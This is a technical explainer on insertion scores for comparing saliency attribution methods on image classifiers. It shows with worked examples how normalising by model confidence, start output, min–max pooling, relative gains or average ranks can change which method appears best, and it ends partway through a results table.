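# Normalising insertion scores to compare saliency attribution methods

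## What an insertion score measures and why two scores may not be comparable

A saliency map gives each pixel of an image a value for its importance to one output of a model. The model is usually an image classifier, a neural network that takes a photograph and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, and the output is the probability of one class, say "husky". People view the map as a heatmap over the photograph. If the hot region is the snow behind the dog, the classifier has probably learned to recognise snow. Researchers have proposed dozens of procedures for producing these maps, called attribution methods.

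These methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order of importance. There is also no correct map to check against. A human can draw a box around the dog, but a map that highlights the snow may be accurate, because the snow may be what drives the output.

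Researchers test a saliency map on the model itself. They mask the whole image, restore the pixels in the map's order of importance, and measure how fast the model's output for the class recovers. If the order is right, a few pixels should be enough to restore most of the output. The insertion score summarises this recovery as a single number, and papers print tables of these scores for many methods and models. The scores in those tables are hard to compare because they depend on much more than the quality of the map.

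### The attribution methods

Here x is the image, x_i is one of its pixels and f(x) is the model's output for the class being explained. The method that takes the least compute uses the plain gradient ∂f/∂x_i, often without its sign, which measures how much the output would change if pixel i changed slightly. Its known weakness is saturation. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model with one input, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Moving from x = 0 to x = 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so a gradient taken there makes the input look almost irrelevant.

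Integrated gradients deal with saturation by adding up gradients along a path. The path starts at a reference input x′, the attribution baseline, which is often a black image, and runs in a straight line to x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

The values for all pixels sum to f(x) − f(x′). In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum over a chosen number of steps. Blur integrated gradients use a different path, from a heavily blurred copy of the image through progressively sharper ones. *IDGI* (Yang, Wang and Bilgic, 2023) describes guided integrated gradients as keeping the two endpoints but looking for a path that avoids directions of high gradient, where a short stretch could otherwise dominate the total. SmoothGrad averages plain gradients over many copies of the image with random noise added, which removes much of the speckle.

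Some methods need only the model's outputs. Occlusion slides a patch over the image and records how far the output drops at each position. LIME divides the image into superpixels (connected patches of pixels), masks random sets of them, and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. Each superpixel's coefficient is its importance. RISE multiplies the image by each of thousands of random masks. Each mask begins as a coarse grid of zeros and ones, which RISE enlarges to the size of the image and shifts at random. The saliency map is the average of the masks, weighted by the model's output on each masked image. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) interprets a pixel's value more simply as the model's mean output over the masks that leave that pixel visible, if we ignore the soft edges of the enlarged masks.

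Grad-CAM takes the feature maps from the last convolutional layer of a network, weights each by its average gradient, sums them, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Its maps are therefore smooth and coarse, while gradient methods produce fine, noisy ones.

### The insertion procedure

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced the insertion score together with the method of that name. The procedure for one image, one class and one saliency map is this:

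1. Sort the pixels from most to least important according to the map.
2. Make the start image, which is the image with every pixel masked, and record the model's output on it. This is the start output b, and it is also the first point of the curve, p_0.
3. Copy the next N pixels in the order from the original image into the masked one, and record the new output p_k.
4. Repeat until the image is whole again. The last point, p_K, is the original output t.
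5. Plot the outputs against the share of restored pixels, k/K, which runs from 0 to 1, and take the area under the curve.

The sequence p_0, …, p_K is the insertion curve, and the area is the raw insertion score S. With the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points by straight lines,

S = (1/K) × (p_0/2 + p_1 + p_2 + … + p_(K−1) + p_K/2)

A higher score is better. If f is a probability, S lies between 0 and 1. Some descriptions of the test instead use logits, the raw class scores from which the network computes its probabilities. Logits have no upper limit and can be negative, so the area under a logit curve is not on the same scale as the area under a probability curve.

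A small error in the published pseudocode makes the first recorded output f of the original image, when the procedure clearly calls for f of the blurred one. Implementing the pseudocode literally would add (t − b)/(2K) to every score, which is about 0.02 for a confident model and 20 steps.

Deletion reverses the insertion test by starting from the whole image and masking pixels in order of importance. A low area under the curve is good, because the output should drop sharply once the important pixels have gone. Petsiuk and colleagues masked pixels differently in the two tests. For insertion they started from a blurred image, because restoring pixels to a plain canvas creates sharp edges, and a classifier can mistake an oval region on a gray background for a balloon. They also noted that the blurred start "gives higher scores for all methods". For deletion they set pixels to a constant, because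 a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. Other papers, such as *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022), use one masked state for both tests.

### An example with four patches

Take a photograph of a dog and cut it into four patches: head, body, grass and sky. The classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.90 on the whole photograph and 0.10 on the start image, so t = 0.90 and b = 0.10. Two attribution methods produce these maps:

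| Patch | Map A | Map B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Body | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Grass | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Sky | 0.02 | 0.15 |

Map A gives the order head, body, grass, sky. Map B gives grass, head, sky, body. Restoring one patch at a time produces two curves:

| Patches restored | Visible under map A | Output | Visible under map B | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | nothing | 0.10 | nothing | 0.10 |
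| 1 | head | 0.60 | grass | 0.10 |
| 2 | head, body | 0.85 | grass, head | 0.60 |
| 3 | head, body, grass | 0.90 | grass, head, sky | 0.65 |
| 4 | everything | 0.90 | everything | 0.90 |

The areas are

S_A = (0.05 + 0.60 + 0.85 + 0.90 + 0.45)/4 = 0.71

S_B = (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.60 + 0.65 + 0.45)/4 = 0.46

Map A scores higher because map B starts by inserting a patch of grass, which does not raise the output. The two curves have the same endpoints and differ only at the three points in between. The values in each map affect the score only through the order they give the patches. If map A had given the head 0.97 and the other three patches 0.01 or less, in the same order, its score would still be 0.71.

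The deletion test removes patches in the order of map A. If the output is 0.40 on body, grass and sky together, 0.12 on grass and sky, and 0.10 on the sky alone, the deletion curve is 0.90, 0.40, 0.12, 0.10, 0.10, and its area is 0.28. None of the three intermediate images occurred in the insertion test, because deletion leaves the least important patches visible, whereas insertion shows the most important ones. If both tests mask pixels in the same way, the deletion score of a map equals the insertion score of the same map in reverse order.

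A map can therefore do well on one test and badly on the other. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, ran both tests on 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection for this work, with a ResNet50V2 classifier. Integrated gradients and RISE scored almost the same on deletion, at 0.123 and 0.127. On insertion, RISE scored 0.546 and integrated gradients 0.264, not far above the 0.233 for restoring pixels in random order. Random ordering scored nearly the same on deletion, at 0.235, as expected, because the reverse of a random order is also random.

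### Two things called "baseline", and three counts

The literature uses "baseline" for both the attribution baseline and the start image. The attribution baseline is part of the method and helps to determine the saliency map. It is the x′ in the formula for integrated gradients, and plain gradients have none. The start image is part of the test and is used only after the map is finished, so changing it changes the curve but not the map. Fel and colleagues use "baseline" in both senses and also label their random ordering "Random Baseline". *IDGI* uses the word as the heading for a list of competing methods.

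The difference is easy to miss because the two images are often the same. Yang and colleagues, for example, use a black image both as the starting point for integrating gradients and as the starting point for the insertion test. A pixel value of zero is also ambiguous, because many classifiers expect images with an average colour already subtracted. Zero may therefore mean gray in one pipeline and black in another.

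Three counts cause similar trouble:

- The sample count is the number of model evaluations that go into one saliency map. These may be integration steps, noisy copies or random masks. A higher count changes the map, usually by making it less noisy.
- The curve steps are the points at which the tester measures the insertion curve, K in the formula. More of them trace the curve for a given map more finely.
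- The number of test images is how many photographs the average score covers. More of them make the average more precise, and the individual maps stay as they were.

*IDGI* used 200 integration steps for each map, restored 5% of the pixels at each of 20 curve steps, and averaged over 33,000 to 39,000 photographs. "200 steps" in one paper and "20 steps" in another may therefore refer to different things. Petsiuk and colleagues use the same letter, N, for the number of random masks and for the number of pixels in each insertion step.

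When the curve has few steps, the score depends noticeably on how the area is computed. Using the output at the start of each interval instead of the end lowers the score by (t − b)/K. This difference is 0.20 for the photograph of the dog, and would still be 0.04 with 20 steps. Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, restored 448 pixels at a time, which gives 112 steps for a 224 by 224 pixel image and reduces the difference to less than 0.01.

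Two scores may also be based on different test images, which the number of images may not reveal. Yang and colleagues tested each classifier only on the photographs it labelled correctly, so the number of photographs varies, and the scores of two classifiers in their table are based on partly different photographs.

### Sources of incomparability

*MCIR* (2026), a paper on explaining models whose input features depend on one another, lists what must stay fixed for a difference between two insertion curves to be evidence about the attributions: the model, the test data, the rule for replacing features, the output measure and the insertion schedule. Comparisons in the literature often let one or more of these vary. The choices made in producing the maps also vary, and five problems recur.

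An insertion score depends partly on t, the model's confidence in the original image. Every insertion curve ends at t, so a confident model has more room under its curve. Suppose two images each score 0.30, and both curves start at 0.05. If t = 0.35, the output can score 0.30 by climbing in a straight line to t over the first third of the pixels and staying there. That is a good map, because no ordering can score more than 0.35 unless the output overshoots t along the way, which does happen when the missing pixels hold distractions. If t = 0.95, a straight-line rise over the whole test would already score 0.50. To score only 0.30, the curve has to do something like stay flat at 0.05 until 44% of the pixels are back and then start to climb. A score of 0.30 is therefore high for the first image but low for the second.

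The effect is large in practice. Nourelahi and colleagues used nine attribution methods to compare ordinary classifiers with "robust" ones, which are trained on images altered to fool them. Robust classifiers are less confident. On images that both versions labelled correctly, the mean confidence of a ResNet-50 was 0.89 with ordinary training and 0.56 with robust training. The ordinary classifiers scored better on insertion with every method, and the robust ones scored better on deletion, as one would expect if confidence sets the height of the curves. When they checked the maps against boxes that humans had drawn around the object, they found no significant difference for most kinds of method, and an advantage for the robust classifiers with the gradient methods. Judged by insertion scores alone, the ordinary classifiers would have seemed to have better saliency maps with every method.

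The curve begins at b, the model's output on the start image, so a high b adds area that the saliency map did not contribute. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found in *Back to the Baseline* that classifiers confidently predict some class on most kinds of fully masked image. As a result, b will be near zero for most photographs, because they belong to other classes, but it can be large for photographs of the predicted class.

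The choice of start image may favour methods that probe the model with images much like those in the insertion test, and this advantage may have little to do with the quality of their maps. *Believe The HiPe* (2021) introduces one such method and says it was expected to do well on insertion because of this similarity. It scored better than every method it was compared with.

Many attribution methods give negative values to pixels that count against the class, so the tester has to decide whether to sort pixels by signed or absolute value. If map A had given the grass −0.70, sorting by signed value would restore the grass last, while sorting by absolute value would restore it first. Sarpong and Commey give both signed and unsigned versions of plain gradients and SmoothGrad, so you can't tell from a method's name alone which version was used.

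The quality of a method's saliency map can depend on how many times the method evaluates the model. Petsiuk and colleagues gave RISE 8,000 masks per image on ResNet50 and 4,000 on the older VGG16, and gave LIME 1,000 samples. Fel and colleagues measured the effect of the evaluation count on their own method, which masks regions by varying amounts and estimates each region's share of the variation in the output. Its deletion score on ResNet50V2 improved from 0.151 with 492 evaluations to 0.121 with 3,936. That improvement of 0.030 is much larger than the method's lead of 0.002 over integrated gradients, the next best method in that comparison.

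## When rescaling scores can change the order of methods

Most proposals for making insertion scores comparable subtract one number from the score and divide by another:

S′ = (S − a)/c

Ratio normalisation divides by the original output, so a = 0 and c = t. Endpoint normalisation subtracts the start output and divides by the original output minus the start output, so a = b and c = t − b. Applying the formula to every point of the insertion curve gives the same result as applying it only to the area, because the area is a weighted average of the points p_0, …, p_K with weights that add up to 1. Subtracting a from every point therefore lowers the area by a, and dividing every point by c divides the area by c.

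Depending on where a and c come from, this formula can leave a ranking of attribution methods untouched or turn it upside down. Take two methods, A and B, on one image. If the same a and c apply to both, then

S′_A − S′_B = (S_A − S_B)/c

The shift a cancels in the gap between two methods' scores on the same image, and a positive c changes the size of that gap but not its sign, so the better method on that image stays better. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, rely on the same fact when they rewrite eight tests of explanations, including the insertion score, in a common form. They allow a positive rescaling and a shift, with constants that may depend on the input and the model but not on the explanation, because such a change cannot affect how a test ranks two explanations of the same output.

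Papers usually rank methods by their average scores over hundreds or thousands of images. Rescaling can change the order of these averages even when it doesn't change the order of the methods on any single image.

| What a and c depend on | Order on one image | Order of the averages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model only | Stays | Stays |
| The image, with the same values for every method | Stays if c > 0 | Can change if c varies |
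| The method | Can change | Can change |
| The pool of compared methods, image by image | Stays | Can change, even when only the pool changes |

### Constants fixed for a model

If a tester divides every score by the model's mean confidence over the whole test set, the constants a and c are the same for every image. The mean of S′ is then (mean of S − a)/c, the same formula as for single scores. Methods tested on that model therefore keep their order, and the gaps between their mean scores keep the same proportions.

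This kind of rescaling changes comparisons between models. For the two versions of ResNet-50 that Nourelahi and colleagues tested, dividing by mean confidence would raise the ordinary model's scores by 12% and the robust model's by 79%. That could change which model appears to have the better saliency maps, but the ranking of the nine attribution methods within each model would not change. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) describes much the same pattern for a related score on text classifiers, where rescaling reordered the models but rarely the methods within one model.

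Rescaling can change the order of methods when a paper averages scores over several models. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, trained a network, Ra-NEM, to produce saliency maps that do well on insertion and deletion. They scored each method by its insertion score minus its deletion score and averaged the results over four classifiers. Ra-NEM came first with 0.494, and RISE had 0.422. On one of the four, VGG16, RISE came first and Ra-NEM fifth, 0.139 behind. Dividing each classifier's scores by a different constant before averaging would give VGG16 more weight if its constant were small. The published figures imply that RISE would overtake Ra-NEM if VGG16 counted about 3.1 times as much as each of the other classifiers. That is a large difference in weight, so Ra-NEM's lead is fairly safe, but a lead of 0.01 with the same disagreement on VGG16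 would not be.

### Constants that vary by image

In ratio normalisation, c is the original output t, which differs from image to image but is the same for every method. The lead of A over B, averaged over n images, becomes

(1/n) × Σ_i (S_A,i − S_B,i)/c_i

This is a weighted sum of the leads on the individual images, and the weight of each image is 1/c_i. Images on which the model is unsure have a small c and count for more. Two images are enough to produce a flip:

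| Image | t | A | B | A/t | B/t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Mean | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Method A has the higher raw mean, 0.33 to B's 0.32. After each image's scores are divided by its t, B has the higher mean, 0.55 to 0.48. A still scores higher on image 1 and B on image 2, but image 2 now has 4.5 times the weight of image 1, because t is 0.90 for image 1 and 0.20 for image 2. A ratio of 1.5 would have been enough to cancel A's advantage, since A's raw score is 0.06 higher on image 1 and B's is 0.04 higher on image 2.

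Dividing the mean score by the mean of t also normalises by the original output, but it gives the opposite winner to the table. A gets 0.33/0.55 = 0.60 and B gets 0.32/0.55 = 0.58, so A leads. This is a ratio of means, and it keeps the order of the unnormalised mean scores because it uses the same constant, 0.55, for both images. The figures in the table are means of ratios. A tester who averages the insertion curves over all images and then divides the mean curve by its last point has computed a ratio of means, perhaps without noticing. The phrase "normalised by the original output" can describe either calculation.

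Both calculations are valid. The mean of ratios is better for measuring what share of the original output a method recovers on a typical image, but a few images with very low confidence can dominate it. An image with t = 0.01 has 90 times the weight of one with t = 0.90. Restricting the average to correctly classified images reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because with a thousand classes the top class can be correct at a probability of just 0.2.

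The order of two methods can also change only if each beats the other on some images. If A beats B on every image, every term in the sum is positive, so no set of positive weights can put B ahead. The share of images on which A beats B is the same before and after rescaling, which makes it useful to report beside the averages. In practice, rescaling often leaves the order unchanged. Yang and colleagues, for instance, report both raw and ratio-normalised scores, and their seven methods on the classifier DenseNet201 rank the same in both.

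Subtracting the same amount from every method's score keeps the methods in the same order. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) adapts the test to models that predict a quantity, such as the price of a house, where neither end of the curve need be near zero. It counts only the area between the curve and a straight line joining the curve's first and last points. The area under that line is (b + t)/2, where b and t are the model's outputs at the two ends, and it is the same for every method, whatever the order in which the method restores the inputs. Subtracting it changes the scores but not the differences between methods, either on each input or on average.

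They also point out that in regression, the scores at the two ends of the curve, b for the start image and t for the original, can be nearly equal. Subtracting (b + t)/2 causes no trouble then, but dividing by t − b would give that input an enormous weight. If the start image scores higher than the original, t − b is negative, and dividing by it reverses the order of the methods on that image.

### Constants that depend on the method

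When each method has its own a and c, rescaling can put the methods in any order. A tester can cause this by accident by rescaling each curve by its own lowest and highest points, so that every curve runs from 0 to 1. Curves often begin at their minimum and end at their maximum, in which case the constants are b and t. But if a curve rises above t, its highest point replaces t as a constant, and the order of the methods can change.

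Suppose the start output is 0.10 and the original output is 0.90, and two methods produce these curves on the same image:

| Method | Curve | Raw score | Lowest and highest point | Rescaled score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.10, 0.60, 0.85, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.10 and 0.90 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.10, 0.60, 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.10 and 0.99 | 0.74 |

B's curve is at least as high as A's at every step, but B scores lower than A after rescaling. This is because B's third point is so high that it raises the divisor for the whole curve.

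*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses a normalisation of this kind, rescaling each mean curve by that curve's own minimum and maximum. The paper introduces HiT, an image classifier whose output is a sum of contributions from separate patches, and compares HiT's built-in saliency maps with maps from other classifiers. The classifiers are calibrated differently, so some rescaling is needed. In most of the comparison, each classifier has its own kind of map, so there is no separate ranking of methods to preserve. But Grad-CAM and attention rollout (a method that traces attention weights back through the layers) are both applied to the same classifier, DeiT-B. They share t and b, so their raw scores were already comparable, and the rescaling could swap their order if one mean curve has a higher peak than the other.

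The paper compares three kinds of map on HiT itself using raw scores, and notes that no normalisation is needed. On ImageNet with a blurred start image, the built-in maps scored 0.58, Grad-CAM 0.53 and rollout 0.45.

*Why do These Match?* (2019), an earlier paper on models that judge how similar two images are, rescales the similarity scores to lie between 0 and 1 "for each image pair across these thresholds", where the thresholds are the steps of the curve. The paper gives no formula, and this wording has two possible readings. If each method's curve has its own minimum and maximum, rescaling can again change the order of the methods. If all methods on a pair share one minimum and maximum, their order on that pair does not change.

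### Constants taken from the pool of compared methods

Min–max scaling is a familiar way to put scores on a common footing. For each image, the best method in the comparison gets 1, the worst gets 0, and the others fall in between:

S′ = (S − lowest score on this image)/(highest score on this image − lowest score on this image)

On any one image, all methods share the same constants and keep their order. The constants come from the other competitors, however, so the average can change when a competitor joins. Here are raw scores for three images:

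| Method | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Raw mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

With only A and B in the pool, the winner on each image gets 1 and the loser 0. A wins twice, so it leads by 0.67 to 0.33. Now add C, which is the worst method on every image:

| Method | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Mean |
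| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

B now leads, although the saliency maps and raw scores of A and B have not changed. C scored badly on images 1 and 2, which widened the range there from 0.10 to 0.50 and shrank A's rescaled leads. On image 3, C scored close to A, so the range only grew from 0.06 to 0.08 and B's rescaled lead stayed large.

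C could be method B itself, run with too few samples to produce a decent map. Studies of sample counts often pool every combination of method and count, such as RISE with 100, 1,000 and 8,000 masks. B would then have moved into first place because the pool included a bad run of B.

Rescaling with a single minimum and maximum from the table of average scores keeps the methods in the same order, because the constants are the same for every image. The rescaled scores still depend on which methods are compared, so 0.8 in one paper may not mean the same as 0.8 in another.

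*Doctor XAvIer* (Ngai and Rudzicz, 2022) uses a milder pool-based constant. Its model diagnoses patients from their conversations with doctors. To compare attribution methods, Ngai and Rudzicz drop features in order of importance and plot the model's accuracy until 20% are gone. They then divide the area under the curve by the largest possible area, whose height they set to the highest accuracy any compared method reaches. Every curve starts from the same accuracy, with all features present, so a new method changes the divisor only if its curve rises above the previous maximum. This can happen because dropping a feature correlated with others sometimes improves the model.

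Lower scores are better in this test, and integrated gradients scored lower than Shapley values (a method that averages each feature's effect over many combinations of the others) in all seven diagnostic groups. For ADHD, integrated gradients scored 0.48 and Shapley values scored 0.77. No positive reweighting of the groups could therefore have changed which method scored better overall. Some groups are very small, the smallest having only three patients, but that is a sampling problem unrelated to the divisor.

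### Gains over a reference method

Some papers give up on a common scale and report how much better a method is than a chosen reference. The relative gain of a score X over a reference score R is

rel∆(X, R) = (X − R)/R

*Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) reports percentage changes from the original model for DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. One modification of the procedure raised the insertion score by 0.84% and the deletion score, where lower is better, by 16.2%. Deletion scores are usually much smaller than insertion scores, so the same absolute change gives a larger percentage and looks more serious. With the scores that Fel and colleagues found for RISE, a change of 0.01 would be 1.8% of the insertion score and 7.9% of the deletion score.

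Relative gain discards the absolute level. Averaging it image by image also weights each image by 1/R, so the choice of reference matters. With C as the reference in the three-image example, the mean gains are 336% for A and 276% for B. A leads again, whereas min–max scaling of the same nine scores put B first.

Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, ran into the problem of scale while testing VRISE, a version of RISE that masks the image with irregular polygons instead of squares. Insertion scores in this master's thesis mostly lay between 0.6 and 0.8 and deletion scores between 0.05 and 0.15. Averaging absolute differences over both tests would have let insertion dominate, so Sakowicz used relative gains. These have a flaw of their own when the reference is already near 1. If R = 0.95, the largest possible gain is 5.3%, while the largest possible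 loss is 100%. For such cases the thesis defines a second measure:

norm∆(X, R) = (X − R)/max(1 − R, ε) if X ≥ R

norm∆(X, R) = (X − R)/max(R, ε) if X < R

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The measure always lies between −1 and 1. A positive value is the share of the possible improvement that the new method achieved, and a negative value is the share of the possible deterioration. Raising a score from 0.95 to 0.975 is a relative gain of only 2.6%, but norm∆ is 0.5 because the increase covers half the distance to 1. The measure is especially useful when insertion and deletion scores are averaged together, because Sakowicz first replaces each deletion score X with 1 − X, which is typically around 0.9.

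On a single image, norm∆ keeps the order of methods, because a higher X always gives a higher value. Averaging over images can change the order, because norm∆ gives improvements and deteriorations different weights, which depend on R. Suppose the reference scores 0.80 on two images and the new method scores 0.90 and 0.60. The values of norm∆ are 0.50 and −0.25, for an average of +0.125, although the mean raw score fell from 0.80 to 0.75. If the new method is the reference instead, the old one gets −0.11 and 0.50, for an average of +0.19, so by this measure each method improves on the other.

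Relative gains can also change the order of methods when they are averaged image by image. If one method scores 0.20 and 0.40 on two images and the other scores 0.40 and 0.20, each has an average gain of 25% over the other, although both have a mean score of 0.30. A paper that averages gains this way should also report the raw means.

The ceiling of 1 in norm∆ is also too high for insertion, because the highest achievable score is usually close to t. On an image with t = 0.50, a method that improves from 0.40 to 0.50 may have improved as much as possible, but its norm∆ is only 0.17.

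### Average ranks

Ranks remove the scale altogether. Within each block, which may be an image, a dataset or a model, the best method gets rank 1, the next rank 2 and so on, and the tester averages each method's ranks over all blocks. The Friedman test then checks whether the ranks differ more than they would if every order were equally likely in every block. For m methods and N blocks, with R_j the sum of the ranks of method j, its statistic is

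12/(N m (m + 1)) × Σ_j (R_j − N(m + 1)/2)²

If the result is significant, the Nemenyi test looks for the pairs of methods that differ. It treats two methods as different when their average ranks are further apart than a critical difference,

CD = q × √(m(m + 1)/(6N))

where q depends on the number of methods and the significance level.

When the blocks are images, using ranks removes the effect of image-dependent constants, because dividing all the scores on an image by t doesn't change their ranks. But ranks discard the size of every difference. In the two-image example above, A and B tie with one win each. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023) notes that the Nemenyi test treats marginal differences "in exactly the same way as substantial differences". For example, a method that wins 60% of images by 0.001 and loses the rest by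 0.2 ranks higher.

In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 attribution methods on eight image classifiers with 1,000 photographs. Their Friedman tests treat each classifier as a block, so N is 8, not 1,000. The photographs are used only to calculate each method's mean score on each classifier. The Friedman test needs complete blocks, which excludes two methods that read a model's attention weights and do not work on every classifier. That leaves 11 methods and a critical difference of 5.34 ranks, about half of the scale. They ran a separate test for each of five measures, none of which is the insertion score.

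SmoothGrad had the best average rank, 2.94, on the measure of whether a map's highest point falls on the object, but it differed significantly from only two of the other ten methods. Nishankar and colleagues therefore treat only large differences as meaningful. Ranks also varied widely between models. Grad-CAM ranked first on this measure on ResNet-50, a conventional convolutional network, but last on EfficientViT-B2, which uses a different architecture.

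Under this design, ratio normalisation could still change the order of methods by insertion score. The design ranks methods by their average scores over images, and dividing each image's score by t before averaging can change the order of those averages, as it did for A and B. To prevent this, one has to rank the methods on each image before averaging.

*One-Shot Clustering for Federated Learning Under Clustering-Agnostic Assumption* (2025) ranks algorithms for training models, rather than saliency methods, by their insertion and deletion scores over repeated test runs. Models trained in different ways can have different values of t and b within the same block, and ranking does not correct for this.

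A method's rank also depends on which other methods are in the comparison. In *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) construct a case with 20 datasets in which A scores 50 and B scores 80 on the first ten, and the scores are swapped on the other ten. Compared alone, A and B are tied. When three more algorithms are added, the average ranks of A and B differ by 1.5, which exceeds the critical difference of 1.4, so the test finds a significant difference between them. The added algorithms rank between A and B on the first ten datasets, which widens B's lead in rank. On the other ten, two rank above both A and B and the third ranks below both, so A's lead does not widen.

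Benavoli and colleagues note that this can arise in an ordinary paper that includes weaker variants of its own method. Suppose the new method and a rival each win on half the images, and the paper adds three variants that beat the rival whenever the main version does. The rival ranks fifth when the new method wins, but the new method ranks second when the rival wins. The new method's average rank is therefore 1.5 and the rival's is 3, even though each beats the other equally often. Running one attribution method at several sample counts and ranking all the runs together would have the same effect.

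A larger pool of methods can also make a test miss a real difference. In a simulation by Benavoli and colleagues with five algorithms and 20 datasets, a test that compared only algorithms A and B detected the difference between them 94% of the time. The test on average ranks detected it 4.6% of the time, because including three much better algorithms raised the critical difference without widening the gap between the average ranks of A and B.

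They recommend testing each pair separately, with a correction for the number of pairs. The sign test counts how often A beats B. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the size of the differences. It ranks them by absolute size and compares the ranks of A's wins with those of B's wins. Møller and colleagues used the Wilcoxon test to compare Ra-NEM with each rival. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) uses it to compare each method with a map of random values. It also reports the median difference in score, which recovers some of the information about size that is lost in ranking.

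For insertion scores, the sign test has the advantage that rescaling each image's scores by a positive constant cannot change its result, even if the constant differs between images. Such rescaling can change the result of a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences by size. In the two-image example, A's win of 0.06 is the larger difference in raw scores, so it gets the higher rank. After division by t, A's win is 0.07 and B's is 0.20, so B's gets the higher rank. A paper that reports a Wilcoxon test on insertion scores therefore has to state whether the scores were divided by t first.

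## Rescaling by the model's output on the original and masked images

The outputs b and t are convenient for rescaling because the test already produces them and they do not depend on which methods are compared. Some papers only divide by t, while others also subtract b.

### Dividing by the original output

Ratio normalisation divides each point p_k by t, so the last point becomes 1 and the score becomes S/t. If the curve starts near zero, the result is roughly the share of the original output that the restored pixels recover, averaged over the test. The two earlier images that both scored 0.30, with t = 0.35 and t = 0.95, have normalised scores of 0.86 and 0.32.

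The ratio was in use by 2019, when *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) introduced the softmax information curve. Softmax turns a classifier's logits into probabilities. According to the survey *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), the curve's vertical axis is the median, over images, of the probability on the partly masked image divided by the probability on the original. Its horizontal axis, covered in the last part of this section, is not the share of restored pixels. Yang and colleagues applied the same ratio to an ordinary insertion curve and called it the "probability ratio".

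Their paper proposes IDGI, an add-on for integrated gradients and its variants. At each integration step, IDGI divides the change in the model's output among the pixels in proportion to their squared gradients. Yang and colleagues tested it by restoring 5% of the pixels at a time to a black image. These are their raw and ratio-normalised scores for the classifier DenseNet201, with the second score divided by the first in the last column:

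| Method | Raw score | Ratio-normalised | Factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 0.329 | 0.354 | 1.076 |
| Integrated gradients with IDGI | 0.457 | 0.492 | 1.077 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.341 | 0.370 | 1.085 |
| Guided integrated gradients with IDGI | 0.397 | 0.428 | 1.078 |
| Blur integrated gradients | 0.283 | 0.307 | 1.085 |
| Blur integrated gradients with IDGI | 0.395 | 0.425 | 1.076 |
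| Plain gradient | 0.204 | 0.222 | 1.088 |

All seven scores rise by about 8%.

The factors are nearly equal, but rounding to three decimals cannot explain their differences, because the plain gradient's factor is at least 1.083 and the factor for integrated gradients with IDGI is at most 1.079. If Yang and colleagues had divided the mean curve by the mean t, every method would have the same factor. The paper's wording is ambiguous, but they must have divided each image's curve by that image's own t. Each factor is then an average of 1/t over the images, weighted by the raw scores, so a method gets a slightly larger factor if it does comparatively well on images where the model's confidence is low.

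Dividing image by image can change how the methods rank on average, but it did not reverse any ranking on the 11 classifiers that Yang and colleagues tested. The closest case was ResNet151V2, where integrated gradients and the guided version tied at a raw score of 0.388, and normalisation put the guided version ahead by 0.400 to 0.399. Two methods swap places only if the lower-scoring method's factor exceeds the other's by a larger percentage than the gap between their raw scores. Within a classifier, the factors never differ by more than about 3%, so only methods with very close raw scores could have swapped.

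Normalisation did change the order of the classifiers. With integrated gradients and IDGI, DenseNet169 has the highest raw score of the 11 at 0.503, ahead of Xception at 0.487. After normalisation, Xception leads with 0.564, followed by InceptionV3 with 0.532 and DenseNet169 with 0.518. DenseNet169 had very high confidence on its test images, so dividing by t raised its score by only 3%, compared with 16% for Xception.

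Singhi and Kumari (2024), in *Strengthening Interpretability*, repeated the experiment on ten classifiers with pretrained weights from PyTorch, where Yang and colleagues had used weights from TensorFlow. In their results the order of methods does change on one classifier, MobileNetV2:

| Method on MobileNetV2 | Raw score | Ratio-normalised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 0.038 | 0.104 |
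| Guided integrated gradients | 0.037 | 0.106 |
| Integrated gradients with IDGI | 0.149 | 0.364 |
| Guided integrated gradients with IDGI | 0.140 | 0.366 |

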